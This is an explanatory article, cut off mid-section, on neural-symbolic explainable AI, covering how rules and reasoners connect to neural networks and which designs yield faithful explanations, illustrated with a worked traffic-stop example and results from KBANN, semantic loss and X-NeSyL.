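# Neural-symbolic architectures for explainable AI: how a deep network and a symbolic reasoner are connected, and which connections give faithful explanations

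## The network, the reasoner and what makes an explanation faithful

Neural-symbolic (or neuro-symbolic) artificial intelligence (AI) combines neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with symbolic reasoners, which apply written rules to named facts. Neural networks work well on raw input such as photographs but leave no readable record of how they reached an answer. Rule-based systems show every step but work poorly on raw input. Researchers who combine the two hope to build a system that can process raw input and still leave a record that people can read.

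Early AI systems that ran on hand-written rules could easily explain their decisions. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, could show users which rules had led to a diagnosis, as Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano note in *Symbols and Neurons* (2026), a review of symbolic methods for explaining deep learning. The field largely gave up this ability when it moved towards neural networks in the 1990s and 2000s. Adding rules back to a system does not automatically restore it, because the system can print a rule next to its decision without having used that rule. Whether the printed explanation matches the computation depends on how the network is connected to the reasoner.

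### Networks, rules and proofs

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called nodes, with weighted connections from each layer to the next. A deep network has many such layers. Each node multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights of their connections, adds them up, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. In the simplest case, the node fires if the total passes a threshold. A training algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them slightly over many examples, so that the network's outputs come closer to the right answers.

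A network that processes images from a car's dashboard camera takes as input a grid of numbers, the brightness of each pixel. Its layers transform these numbers in turn, and the intermediate values are the network's hidden features. The last layer outputs scores, such as 0.9 for "there is a red light" and 0.2 for "there is a pedestrian". An engineer can read every hidden feature, since each is a number in the computer's memory, but she cannot readily tell what any of them stands for. Stan and colleagues give several reasons why deep networks are hard to explain: what a network has learned is spread across many weights, a small change in one layer can have complicated effects after passing through the others, and large networks readily learn correlations that predict the answer but are unrelated to its cause.

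A knowledge base looks nothing like this. It is an explicit store of facts and rules, written in symbols. DeLong, Fernández Mir and Fleuriot (2023), in *Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, give a small example with two facts, likes(alice, bob) and likes(bob, alice), and one rule:

friends(X, Y) ← likes(X, Y) ∧ likes(Y, X)

The arrow stands for "if" and ∧ for "and", so any X and Y are friends if each likes the other. A reasoner is a program that draws conclusions from such a store using fixed rules of inference. Here it substitutes alice for X and bob for Y, finds both conditions among the facts, and concludes friends(alice, bob). A proof is a written record of those steps in order.

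A proof makes an unusually good explanation because anyone who follows it repeats the reasoner's steps. But it can still be hard to read. Stan and colleagues caution that symbolic form alone does not make something understandable, because that also depends on the number of conditions, the length of the rules and the choice of names.

Facts and rules can also be uncertain. DeLong and colleagues give the example of a rule that a drivable object with four wheels is a car, with 75% certainty. A rule can also be strict while the facts it applies to are uncertain. This is usual when a neural network supplies the facts, because the network gives each one a score.

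### A car that must stop

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use a driving example that is small enough to work out by hand. It simplifies BDD-OIA, a driving task with images from dashboard cameras. The knowledge base holds a single rule:

stop ⇔ red_light ∨ pedestrian

In words, the car stops if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian, or both. The "only if" lets the reasoner conclude that the car may go when neither is present. The names red_light and pedestrian are symbols, readable labels for variables that are true or false. Much of the literature calls them concepts. The network that scores them from the image is the concept extractor, and the part that applies the rule to the scores is the inference layer.

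For one image, the concept extractor gives red_light a score of 0.9 and pedestrian a score of 0.2. It also scores green lights, but the rule doesn't use them. Each of the two symbols can be true or false, so there are four cases. If the symbols are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't change the probability of the other, the probability of each case is the product of the probabilities of its two truth values.

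| Case | Calculation | Probability | Action under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light only | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.72 | Stop |
| Red light and pedestrian | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.18 | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.02 | Stop |
| Neither | 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.08 | Go |

The probability of stopping is the sum over the cases in which the rule requires a stop: 0.72 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.92. Marconato and colleagues write the general recipe as a sum of this kind. For an image x and an action y,

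P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x), over all cases c that satisfy the rule together with y.

Their formula also divides by a constant that makes the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. Here the constant is already 1 because each case permits exactly one action.

So the car stops, and the natural explanation is "because there is a red light", since the symbol red_light is true in cases that contribute 0.90 of the 0.92. This explanation of the computation is incomplete because it omits the other 0.02, which comes from a street with a pedestrian and no red light.

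Multiplying the scores assumes that the symbols are independent, but this assumption is optional. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) lists the belief that symbols must be independent among the misconceptions about the field. On real streets, red lights and pedestrians probably go together, since people tend to cross when the traffic has a red light. Without independence, scores of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian allow any probability of stopping from 0.90 to 1.00. The car stops throughout this range, but the accurate explanation changes. At the low end, pedestrians appear only with a red light, so the symbol pedestrian adds nothing to the decision, while at the high end, a pedestrian without a red light accounts for 0.10 of the total.

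### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the system reached its decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about systems that process language, argued that researchers often confused the two. One of its examples is a system with an extra component, trained on human-written explanations, that writes a sentence explaining each decision. The sentences will sound like what a person would say, but nothing guarantees that they describe how the system reached its decision. In the car, such a component could learn to write "stopped for the red light" whenever the image shows a red light, even if something else made the network stop.

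Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

In their view, therefore, asking people to rate explanations cannot test faithfulness, because raters who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether people perform better at a task with explanations than without does not test it either. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users do better with the highlighting because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlighted text had no part in producing any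 of the answers.

Fidelity is a narrower notion that applies when the explanation is itself a model that can make decisions, such as a short list of rules. It is the share of inputs on which that model gives the same output as the original. Engineers often fit a simpler model of this kind, called a surrogate, to imitate a network. Low fidelity shows that the surrogate is wrong about the network somewhere, but high fidelity doesn't show that the two reason in the same way. Suppose a network has learned to stop whenever the car in front has its brake lights on. Cars brake at red lights, so the surrogate "stop for a red light" might agree with the network on every test image and still give the wrong reason for every stop. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that using fidelity as a test assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which is false for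 the brake-light network and its surrogate.

Later definitions keep the general idea but differ on how to measure it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behavior for a particular input. They show that established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures use the drop in the model's score when parts of the input are removed. Sufficiency is the drop when only the parts the explanation cites remain, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the cited parts are removed, and a large drop is good.

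One can apply both measures to the car's inference layer by treating a removed symbol as false. With scores of 0.9 and 0.2, keeping only red_light lowers the probability of stopping from 0.92 to 0.90, and removing red_light lowers it to 0.20. The explanation "because of the red light" therefore does well on both measures. If an image contains a red light and a pedestrian, each with a score of 1, the same explanation is perfect on sufficiency, since the light is enough to stop the car, but has a comprehensiveness of zero, since the car would have stopped without it. Both results are correct because the measures test different claims. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to justify their choice of measure by what the explanation is for.

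*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of the explanations that language models give for their own answers, uses a different standard, under which an explanation is faithful if people who have read it get better at predicting what the model will do with similar inputs. Someone who learns that the car stopped for a red light should be able to predict that it will go when the light turns green and the road is clear. Researchers can apply this standard without opening up the model. The standard is weak in cases like the brake-light network, where an observer with the wrong explanation would predict the network's behavior quite well unless the similar inputs included a red light with no car in front.

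*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026; XAI stands for explainable AI) is stricter. It calls a claim "inherently faithful" only if one can prove or disprove it by running the model itself. "If the light is edited out of the image, the car goes" qualifies, because anyone can make the edit and look at the output. A claim that rests on a surrogate counts as potentially unfaithful evidence, however useful it is.

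This variety arises partly because researchers cannot directly observe how a language model reaches a decision. They therefore judge faithfulness through proxies, as the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, and different proxies can lead to different conclusions. Neural-symbolic systems partly avoid this problem, because when a reasoner derives the decision, its steps are recorded. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) calls such a symbolic record "faithful by construction" and contrasts it with the reasons a language model writes, which are reconstructed after the decision.

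It therefore makes sense to hold neural-symbolic systems to Jacovi and Goldberg's demanding definition, which requires a faithful explanation to reflect the system's reasoning process and not just match its outputs. Such an explanation describes the decision path, the sequence of computations that led from this input to this output.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that a claim that a design is inherently interpretable, and so faithful by construction, needs checking like any other. Researchers had treated attention, which gives more weight to some parts of a network's input than to others, as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that view. Jacovi and Goldberg propose judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no, since a method may be faithful enough to rely on for one task or range of inputs but not for another.

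### Did the symbol matter, and does it mean what it says?

The car's network turns pixels into scores, and its reasoner turns those scores into an action. A proof covers only the reasoner's step. Marra and colleagues state that explanations of this kind are faithful to the explicit symbolic computation but do not by themselves explain how the network produced its symbols. Anyone who wants to rely on "the car stopped because of a red light" therefore needs to know whether the symbol red_light determined the output and whether it represents a red light.

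A proof can accurately describe what the reasoner did and still be false about the scene. Suppose the concept extractor has learned a red_light score that rises for pedestrians as well as for red lights. The car meets a pedestrian on a road without traffic lights and correctly stops, but the proof is "red_light is true, therefore stop." The reasoner did follow that step, although there was no red light. Marconato and colleagues call a wrong assignment of symbols that still gives correct answers a reasoning shortcut. These shortcuts are easy to overlook because in an ordinary logic program a symbol means whatever the programmer intended, but in a neural-symbolic system the programmer chooses only the name, and training determines what the symbol responds to.

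A network might also identify red lights and pedestrians perfectly but choose its action from other hidden features, so that its symbols are accurate but don't affect the action. In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) call a system interpretable if a user can study how it mathematically maps inputs to outputs, and comprehensible if it emits symbols along with its output. A comprehensible system can still be entirely opaque. It gives the user symbols but leaves the user to reason about them.

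An engineer can test whether a symbol determined the output by changing its score by hand, which researchers call an intervention, and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Finding out what the symbol means takes different evidence. She has to compare its scores with what the inputs actually show, for instance by running the concept extractor on images in which people have marked the red lights.

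### Where the knowledge enters, and which part decides

What an explanation can establish depends largely on where the knowledge enters the system and which part makes the final decision. *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning* (Bennetot, Laurent and colleagues, 2019) sorts designs similarly, by whether the knowledge base comes from outside or from the network itself, and by whether the reasoner or the network gives the final output. The main designs compare as follows.

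| Design | Where the knowledge enters | Which part makes the final decision | In the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge fed into the network | During training, or in the network's structure | The network | Training penalizes the network for outputs that break the rule |
| Reasoner that explains | In a separate reasoner beside the network | The network | The network stops the car, and the reasoner derives a reason from red_light |
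| Reasoner that decides | In an inference layer after the network's outputs | The reasoner | The rule turns 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.92 for "stop" |
| Shared hidden features | Between the network's inner layers and the reasoner | Either part, depending on the system | The reasoner receives hidden features as well as, or instead of, named scores |
| Language model with a solver | In a formal problem that the language model writes | The solver, within the problem as written | A language model puts the scene into logic, and a solver derives "stop" |

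When the reasoner makes the decision, its proof is part of how that decision was reached, and most of the remaining doubt is about what the symbols mean. But if the network makes the decision, even a flawless proof may describe steps that the network never took. Bennetot and colleagues raised this objection to a proposal by Doran and colleagues to add a reasoner to a network that outputs symbols.

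Many papers instead use six patterns that the computer scientist Henry Kautz presented at the AAAI conference in 2020, and Stan and colleagues have matched these to the kinds of explanation they allow. In *Symbolic Neuro symbolic*, a neural network takes in symbols such as words and outputs symbols, as in a plain language model; this pattern provides no explanation by itself. In *Symbolic[Neuro]*, a symbolic program controls the system and calls a network. The chess program Stockfish, which Scientific American describes as a neural network paired with a symbolic tree of allowable moves, is close to this, and the search tree can serve as an explanation. *Neuro | Symbolic* is the pipeline in which a network turns raw input into symbols and passes them to a reasoner, as in the calculation of 0.92. Two patterns feed knowledge into the network. In *Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro*, a symbolic program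 generates the training data or labels, and in *NeuroSymbolic*, engineers compile rules into the network's structure. *Neuro[Symbolic]* is a neural system that calls a reasoner when needed, like a language model with a solver. None of the six closely fits a reasoner that only explains a network's decisions, because Kautz sorted systems by their structure, not by how they explain.

Stan and colleagues classify systems by when symbols are introduced. Extraction derives rules from a network after training. Injection puts knowledge into a network before or during training. Hybrid systems run symbolic steps as part of each decision. Of the 273 studies they reviewed, from January 2017 to June 2025, 79 (29%) dealt with extraction, 71 (26%) with injection and 123 (45%) with hybrids. Injection and hybrids became more common after 2020. Most of the studies come from highly ranked journals and conferences,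 and the counts reflect research effort but don't measure how faithful the resulting explanations are. If injected rules shape only the training, the finished network may run without any symbolic part, and Stan and colleagues find that such a system is not guaranteed to offer an explanation when it makes a decision.

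## Feeding a knowledge base into the network

Engineers can feed a knowledge base into a network in three ways: they can penalize outputs that break the rules during training, build the rules into the network's starting weights, or add facts from the knowledge base to its input. In all three cases the decision still comes from the network, so anyone who cites a rule as the reason for a decision has to show that the trained network still works as the rule describes.

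### A penalty for breaking the rule

The training algorithm works by reducing a number called the loss, which usually measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, added a second term, the semantic loss, which measures how far the outputs are from satisfying a rule. For a rule α and a list p of the probabilities that the network gives to the symbols, it is

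L(α, p) = −log Σ [ Π pᵢ × Π (1 − pᵢ) ].

The sum runs over all cases that satisfy the rule. In each case, the first product covers the true symbols and the second covers the false ones. The sum is therefore the probability that the rule holds if the symbols are independent and each is true with the probability the network gives it. The loss is 0 when the rule is certain to hold and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The loss is defined only up to a constant factor, so the logarithm can have any base.

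In this design, the car's network outputs its own score for stop, as well as scores for red_light and pedestrian. Suppose it gives stop a score of 1, red_light 0.9 and pedestrian 0.2. The rule then holds whenever there is a red light, a pedestrian or both. The probability of this is 0.92, so the semantic loss is −ln 0.92, or about 0.083. If the network gives stop a score of 0 and the other two scores stay the same, the rule holds only when there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian. The probability of this is 0.08, so the loss is about 2.53. The engineer multiplies the semantic loss by a chosen weight and adds it to the ordinary loss, so that training reduces both together.

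The semantic loss does not show which output is wrong. A network that outputs "go" with a red_light score of 0.9 can reduce its penalty by raising the score for stop or by lowering the score for red_light. A network that outputs 0 for all three on every image satisfies the rule, so its semantic loss is 0. Only the ordinary loss, which compares the outputs with the correct labels, penalizes that network.

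Listing the cases soon becomes impractical, because their number doubles with each added symbol. Xu and colleagues instead compile the rule into a circuit in which each "and" becomes a multiplication and each "or" an addition. The rule must first be rewritten so that no case satisfies both sides of an "or". Replacing "or" with a plus sign in red_light ∨ pedestrian would give 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, which is not a probability, because the sum counts the case with both twice. The equivalent form red_light ∨ (¬red_light ∧ pedestrian), where ¬ means "not", counts it once and gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. Rewriting the rule doesn't change the semantic loss, which depends only on which cases satisfy the rule. In many other methods, which translate "and" and "or" into approximate arithmetic, two equivalent ways of writing a rule can produce different penalties.

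Xu and colleagues tested the penalty on two tasks whose answers have to fit a strict pattern. In one, a network received a four-by-four grid with some edges missing and had to mark the edges on the shortest path between two points. The rule required the marked edges to form a valid path between those points. In the other, a network received a person's ranking of six kinds of sushi and had to predict how the same person ranked four other kinds. The rule required a proper ranking, with exactly one kind in each position.

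| Task and training | Single outputs correct | Whole answer correct | Answer obeys the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, ordinary loss only | 85.91% | 5.62% | 6.99% |
| Paths, with semantic loss | 83.14% | 28.51% | 69.89% |
| Rankings, ordinary loss only | 75.78% | 1.01% | 2.72% |
| Rankings, with semantic loss | 72.43% | 13.59% | 55.28% |

The penalty made valid answers ten times as common for paths and twenty times as common for rankings, but the trained networks still broke the rule in 30% of the path tests and 45% of the ranking tests. Xu and colleagues deliberately paired difficult rules with simple networks, so a network would probably break a short rule like the car's less often. The rate would still have to be measured, because the method doesn't guarantee that it will be low.

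The penalty is used only during training, so deleting the rule afterwards does not change the network's outputs. Marra and colleagues distinguish between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. A penalty only encourages compliance, because training can accept some violations in exchange for a lower ordinary loss, and nothing checks the outputs on later inputs. Enforcement requires an explicit layer that runs with every decision and can reject or repair an output that breaks the rule. In the car, such a layer might receive a red_light score of 0.9 and a decision to go, and replace that decision with a stop. The guarantee still depends on perception, because if the network gives a real red light a score of 0.1, the layer will not intervene.

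Even when an output obeys the rule, the network may not have used the rule to produce it. The network computes red_light, pedestrian and stop in parallel from the same hidden features. When red_light and stop are both 1, the rule is satisfied, but the score for stop may depend entirely on features that respond to the brake lights of the car in front. If an engineer manually changes the red_light output from 1 to 0, stop stays at 1, because no connection runs from one output to the other. Marra and colleagues see an advantage in keeping the reasoner explicit instead of building its rules into the loss, because people can then inspect how the symbols contributed to a particular prediction.

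### Rules as starting weights

Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, put the rules into the network before training. Their system, KBANN, gives each symbol a node and each condition of a rule a weighted connection. It sets the weights so that the network classifies inputs as the rules do. For the car, the relevant rule is "stop if red_light or pedestrian". KBANN gives both connections a weight of 4 and the stop node a threshold of 2. The node adds up its weighted inputs and subtracts the threshold to get a number z. It then outputs 1 / (1 + e^−z), which is close to 0 when z is well below zero and close to 1 when z is well above it.

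| Inputs that are true | z | Output of the stop node |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0.12 |
| Red light or pedestrian, not both | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0.88 |
| Both | 8 − 2 = 6 | 0.998 |

The node therefore closely approximates "or". With a threshold of 6 it would compute "and", because a single true input would leave z at −2. For a negated condition, KBANN uses a weight of −4. Intermediate conclusions become nodes in the inner layers, so the network has the same shape as the hierarchy of rules.

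For scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the stop node outputs 0.92, the same as the probability calculated from the rule. The match is a coincidence, since for scores of 0.5 and 0.5 the rule gives 0.75 and the node outputs 0.88. The node was built to reproduce "or" for inputs near 0 and 1, and it does not compute probabilities for inputs in between.

So before training, the rule accurately describes the node. But Towell and Shavlik designed KBANN to take rules that are only approximately correct and repair them through training. KBANN therefore adds input features that the rules don't mention but an expert thinks may be relevant. It also adds zero-weight connections between each layer and the next, and shifts all the weights by tiny random amounts. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights to fit the training examples, and it can change the original weights as easily as the added ones.

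As an invented example of how training can change the stop node, suppose the car's red_light input also comes on for red shop signs, and the network has an added input, brake_lights, for the car in front. Training on images of shop signs, where the right answer is "go", lowers the weight of red_light. Images of real red lights usually show a braking car too, so training on them raises the weights of both red_light and brake_lights. Training might end with weights of 1.5 for red_light and 4 for both pedestrian and brake_lights, with the threshold still at 2.

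| Scene | Output before training | Output after training |
|---|---|---|
| Red light with a braking car in front | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Pedestrian | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Red shop sign | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Red light with no car in front | 0.88 | 0.38 |

The trained node does better on the training images because it no longer triggers a stop for shop signs. However, it also fails to trigger one for a red light when the road ahead is empty. Explaining a stop by citing the original rule would therefore describe a computation the node no longer performs, even though it has kept its name and all its original connections.

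Towell and Shavlik's experiments on DNA show that trained networks do depart from their initial rules. One task was to recognize promoters, short sequences that precede genes, in a set of 106 examples, half of which were promoters. The initial rules, taken from the biological literature, classified none of the examples as promoters, so they were right only 50% of the time. On another task, finding the points where a cell cuts superfluous DNA out of a sequence, the initial rules were right 61% of the time. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) reports that the trained networks were more accurate than the initial rules on both tasks. A network that still computed those rules would have made the same mistakes, so the improvement is evidence that the rules no longer describe the network.

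Training could also change what the inner nodes stand for. Towell and Shavlik had to assume that these meanings change little, because they wanted to extract revised rules from the trained network under the original names. In the trained networks they examined, they found the meanings "usually are quite stable", but they also cite Sutton (1986) as suggesting that this may not hold in general. Stable meanings would help with only part of the problem. After training, the car's stop node still means roughly "the car should stop", but the conditions that activate it have changed.

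One of KBANN's two ways to keep the network closer to the rules is to add a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values. If a weight has moved by d, its penalty is d² / (1 + d²), multiplied by a constant the engineer chooses. In the invented case, the weight for red_light has moved by 2.5, which gives 0.86 before that multiplication. A move of 10 would give only 0.99, so a weight that has already moved far can move much further with almost no added penalty. Like the semantic loss, this penalty discourages departures from the rules but doesn't prevent them. Towell and Shavlik did not use it in their 1994 experiments.

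They did use the stricter method of freezing chosen nodes so that training cannot change their incoming weights or thresholds. In the network for finding cutting points, they froze nodes that merely define terms. Freezing guarantees that a node still computes its rule from whatever inputs it receives. However, the unfrozen nodes before it may change what those inputs mean, and those after it may not use its output.

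### Facts as part of the input

The knowledge can also arrive with each question. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, and a chain of triples that share entities forms a path. When someone asks a language model a question, a retrieval program looks up the entities in the question, selects triples or paths that seem relevant, and adds them to the model's input as text. For the question "Must the car stop?", it might supply the path

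scene → contains → red_light → requires → stop.

The model answers "stop", and the system displays the path as its reason. Unlike facts built into a penalty or a set of starting weights, these facts are still there when the network makes its decision, and anyone can read them, correct them or trace them to their source. But the path is an input to the model, and the answer may not depend on it. The training data probably contains many statements that cars stop at red lights, so the model could give the same answer without the path.

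Because the path is plain text, an experimenter can delete it or alter one step, for example by replacing "requires → stop" with "requires → go", and ask again without examining the model's internals. If the answer stays the same after deletion, the path was unnecessary, but the model may still have used it the first time and answered from memory the second time. The same difficulty arises with the car that meets a red light and a pedestrian together, where removing either one changes nothing. If the answer stays "stop" after the path has been altered to lead to "go", the model was not simply following the supplied path in the altered version, which is stronger evidence against the displayed explanation.

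An altered path contradicts what the model learned in training, so the model might follow sensible paths faithfully but override absurd ones. Invented facts avoid this conflict. If the path states that signal K7 is showing "amber-two", and that amber-two requires a stop, the model has no learned facts about the signal to use instead. The experimenter can then change the required action and check whether the answer changes with it. To test whether the model is merely repeating the path's last word, she can also add a second path that ends in "go" but concerns a signal on another street. Only a model that connects the facts correctly will ignore the second path.

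If a model passes all these tests, its answers depend on the supplied facts in the way the path suggests, at least for questions of that kind. The tests provide less evidence about familiar questions, where the model's memory and the path usually agree. They also do not show that the model followed the triples in the displayed order, because many different computations could produce the same pattern of answers. If the model also writes out its reasoning about the path, that text needs separate evidence that it is faithful.

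### Training towards an expert's graph

A more elaborate design uses a knowledge graph to correct the network's explanations during training. In *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations*, Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues (2022) applied it to MonuMAI, a collection of 1,092 photographs of historical façades in four styles: Hispanic-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance and Baroque. Art experts labelled 4,583 architectural elements of fourteen kinds in the photographs. The knowledge graph links each kind of element to the styles it is typical of. For example, a horseshoe arch is typical of the Hispanic-Muslim style, and a rounded arch is typical of both Renaissance and Baroque.

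The EXPLANet classifier works in two stages. First, a detector finds regions of the photograph that seem to contain an architectural element and gives each a probability. The system adds up the probabilities for each of the fourteen kinds of element, and a small second network chooses the style from those totals alone. This arrangement is stronger than the side-by-side outputs of the car trained with a penalty, because the decision has to be based on the element scores. If an engineer changes the score for horseshoe arches, the probability of each style may change.

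Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues use SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, to find out how the second network uses the fourteen scores. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the output. The car's explicit rule gives a small example, with a missing symbol counted as false. If red_light is added first, it raises the probability of stopping from 0 to 0.90, and pedestrian then adds 0.02. If pedestrian is added first, it contributes 0.20, and red_light then adds 0.72. The averages are 0.81 for red_light and 0.11 for pedestrian, which sum to the full 0.92.

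The training method, SHAP-Backprop, compares these contributions with the expert graph. A detected element should count towards the styles it is typical of and against the others. If its contribution to the photograph's true style has the wrong sign, the size of that contribution becomes a penalty. Suppose a flat arch contributes +0.3 towards Renaissance in a Renaissance photograph, although the graph links flat arches only to the Hispanic-Muslim style. The linear version multiplies the detector's loss for that region by 1.3, and the exponential version multiplies it by e^0.3, or about 1.35. Other versions apply the largest such factor to every region in the photograph.

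The method corrects the detector, although the wrong sign arises in the classifier, the network that chooses the style. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues considered penalizing the classifier as well but did not do so in this work. They retrain the classifier after each round of detector training, so the graph can influence it only indirectly, by changing the element scores. If the detector has correctly found a flat arch and the classifier has learned to misuse it, the method trains the detector more heavily on an element it already recognizes.

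To measure the result, they draw a second graph for each test photograph. It links an element to a style if the element is present and counts towards the style, or if it is absent and its absence counts against the style. They then compare this graph with the relevant part of the expert graph, essentially by counting the links that the experts would not have drawn. They call this distance SHAP GED, for graph edit distance, and lower values mean closer agreement. They also tested the method on PASCAL-Part, a collection of everyday objects with labelled parts.

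| Training of EXPLANet | MonuMAI: accuracy | MonuMAI: distance from experts | PASCAL-Part: accuracy | PASCAL-Part: distance from experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without SHAP-Backprop | 86.8% | 0.93 | 82.4% | 0.45 |
| Linear, by region | 86.3% | 0.69 | 79.7% | 0.65 |
| Exponential, by region | 88.6% | 1.16 | 81.0% | 0.55 |
| Linear, by photograph | 87.2% | 0.55 | 80.3% | 0.42 |
| Exponential, by photograph | 88.6% | 1.09 | 82.7% | 0.56 |

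The headline result is that the distance on MonuMAI fell from 0.93 to 0.55. But two of the four versions increased the distance on that dataset, and three of the four increased it on PASCAL-Part, where the best version reduced it only from 0.45 to 0.42. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues attribute the PASCAL-Part results to the dataset's labels, which use the same name for things as different as a person's leg and a sheep's leg. The differences in accuracy on MonuMAI are small. The test set holds a fifth of the photographs, about 218, so the gain from 86.8% to 88.6% means roughly four more were classified correctly.

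The two-stage design itself does not seem to reduce accuracy on MonuMAI, where an ordinary image network, ResNet-101, reached 84.9%. On PASCAL-Part, the same kind of network outperformed EXPLANet, 87.2% to 82.4%, probably because the part names leave out information in the image.

The distance from the expert graph measures an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness, because it compares the explanation with what experts believe about architecture. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues found that flat arches contributed to the Renaissance prediction in their network, which contradicts the expert graph. If SHAP's attribution is correct, the explanation is faithful, but the distance still counts it as an error. Conversely, an explanation copied from the expert graph would have a distance of zero for every network, including one that ignored the architectural elements.

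SHAP-Backprop changes the network, not just the text of its explanation. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues compute the contributions again from the trained classifier, so a fall in the distance may mean that the classifier has come to use the elements more as an art historian would. That inference depends on how accurately SHAP describes the classifier, which agreement with experts cannot show. SHAP also starts from the fourteen scores, so it can show that the score for horseshoe arches favored the Hispanic-Muslim style, but not whether the detector was responding to a horseshoe arch.

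They also built a classifier with no training of its own, which added up the scores of each style's typical elements and chose the style with the highest total. Its reasons agreed with the expert graph by construction, and anyone could have checked them, but it was right only 54.79% of the time. The graph records which elements are typical of a style but not how much each one should count, so EXPLANet had to learn the weighting from examples. Even a network that agreed with every link in the graph would base its decisions partly on information that the graph does not contain.

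### From what shaped the network to why it decided

With these training methods, a rule can take part in training without making any difference to the network. An engineer can check whether it did by training a second network without the rule. Xu and colleagues made this comparison on handwritten digits, with the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. When only 100 training images had labels, adding the semantic loss raised accuracy from 78.46% to 98.38%, because the rule let the network learn from the unlabelled images too. It is reasonable to say that the rule shaped the network in this case. When all the images had labels, the rule had practically no effect, and accuracy went from 99.34% to 99.36%. The labels already obeyed the rule, so a network that fitted them had almost nothing left to correct.

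Even a large effect of this kind is evidence only about the network as a whole. It can show that training with the rule made the network stop more reliably for red lights, which is useful to someone choosing between training methods. But the same network may stop for a red light on one street and for brake lights on the next. To show that the car stopped because of the red light in a particular case, someone has to test that decision, for instance by editing the light out of the image.

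## A reasoner that explains decisions the network makes

An engineer can also leave a trained network unchanged and put a reasoner beside it to explain its decisions. The network outputs an action together with some symbols, and the reasoner uses rules to derive an action from those symbols. In the car, the network outputs "stop" and a high score for red_light, and the reasoner gives the explanation "the car stopped because there is a red light." But the car would have stopped with the reasoner switched off, so the reasoner's proof describes how the network decided only if the network's computation happens to match the rules.

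### The proposal

Doran and colleagues proposed this design because systems that emit symbols leave the user to explain their decisions. In their example, a system analyzes an image and also lists the objects in it. A user who recognizes the objects as common in factories works out why the system gave its answer. Another user with different background knowledge might explain the same answer differently, which Doran and colleagues consider dangerous. They would have a reasoning engine produce the explanation instead, using a knowledge base of how the symbols relate to each other, and they call a system with such an engine "truly explainable". They presented the design as a diagram in a position paper and did not build it.

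In the car, suppose the network outputs 0.97 for stop, 0.9 for red_light and 0.2 for pedestrian. The system treats an output as true if its score is above 0.5, so the reasoner receives the facts that there is a red light and no pedestrian. It applies the rule stop ⇔ red_light ∨ pedestrian and derives "stop". This matches the network's output, so the system prints the derivation as the explanation. Every user gets the same explanation, and anyone who doubts it can look up the rule.

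### Why the derivation may not match the decision

Bennetot and colleagues object that nothing connects the knowledge base to the network's computation. The derivation shows what the network should have concluded from its symbols, but not whether the network reached its output for that reason.

The brake-light network, which bases its decision on the car in front, is a clear case even if its score for red_light is accurate. At a busy junction it stops, and the reasoner prints "red light, therefore stop." The light is red and the rule does require a stop, but the explanation is false because the network stopped for the car in front.

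Bennetot and colleagues compare the possible designs by where the knowledge base comes from and which part gives the final output.

| Origin of the knowledge base | Origin of the final output | Explains the network? | Exposes its reasoning mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | Network | No | Yes |
| External | Reasoner | No | No |
| The network | Reasoner | Yes | Yes |

The first row is the proposal by Doran and colleagues. In the second row, the reasoner makes the decision instead of the network, so the network no longer draws a conclusion that could be wrong. Bennetot and colleagues say that such a system does not explain why the network detected the features it did, although its proof does cover the step from symbols to decision. The third row is their own proposal. Most research on extracting rules from networks uses the remaining combination, in which the network both supplies the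 rules and makes the decision.

### What a conflict can reveal

The "yes" in the first row is an advantage because the engineer learns that something is wrong when the network's action differs from the one the reasoner derives. Suppose the brake-light network processes 1,000 test images. It stops for braking cars and pedestrians, but red lights have no effect on its action.

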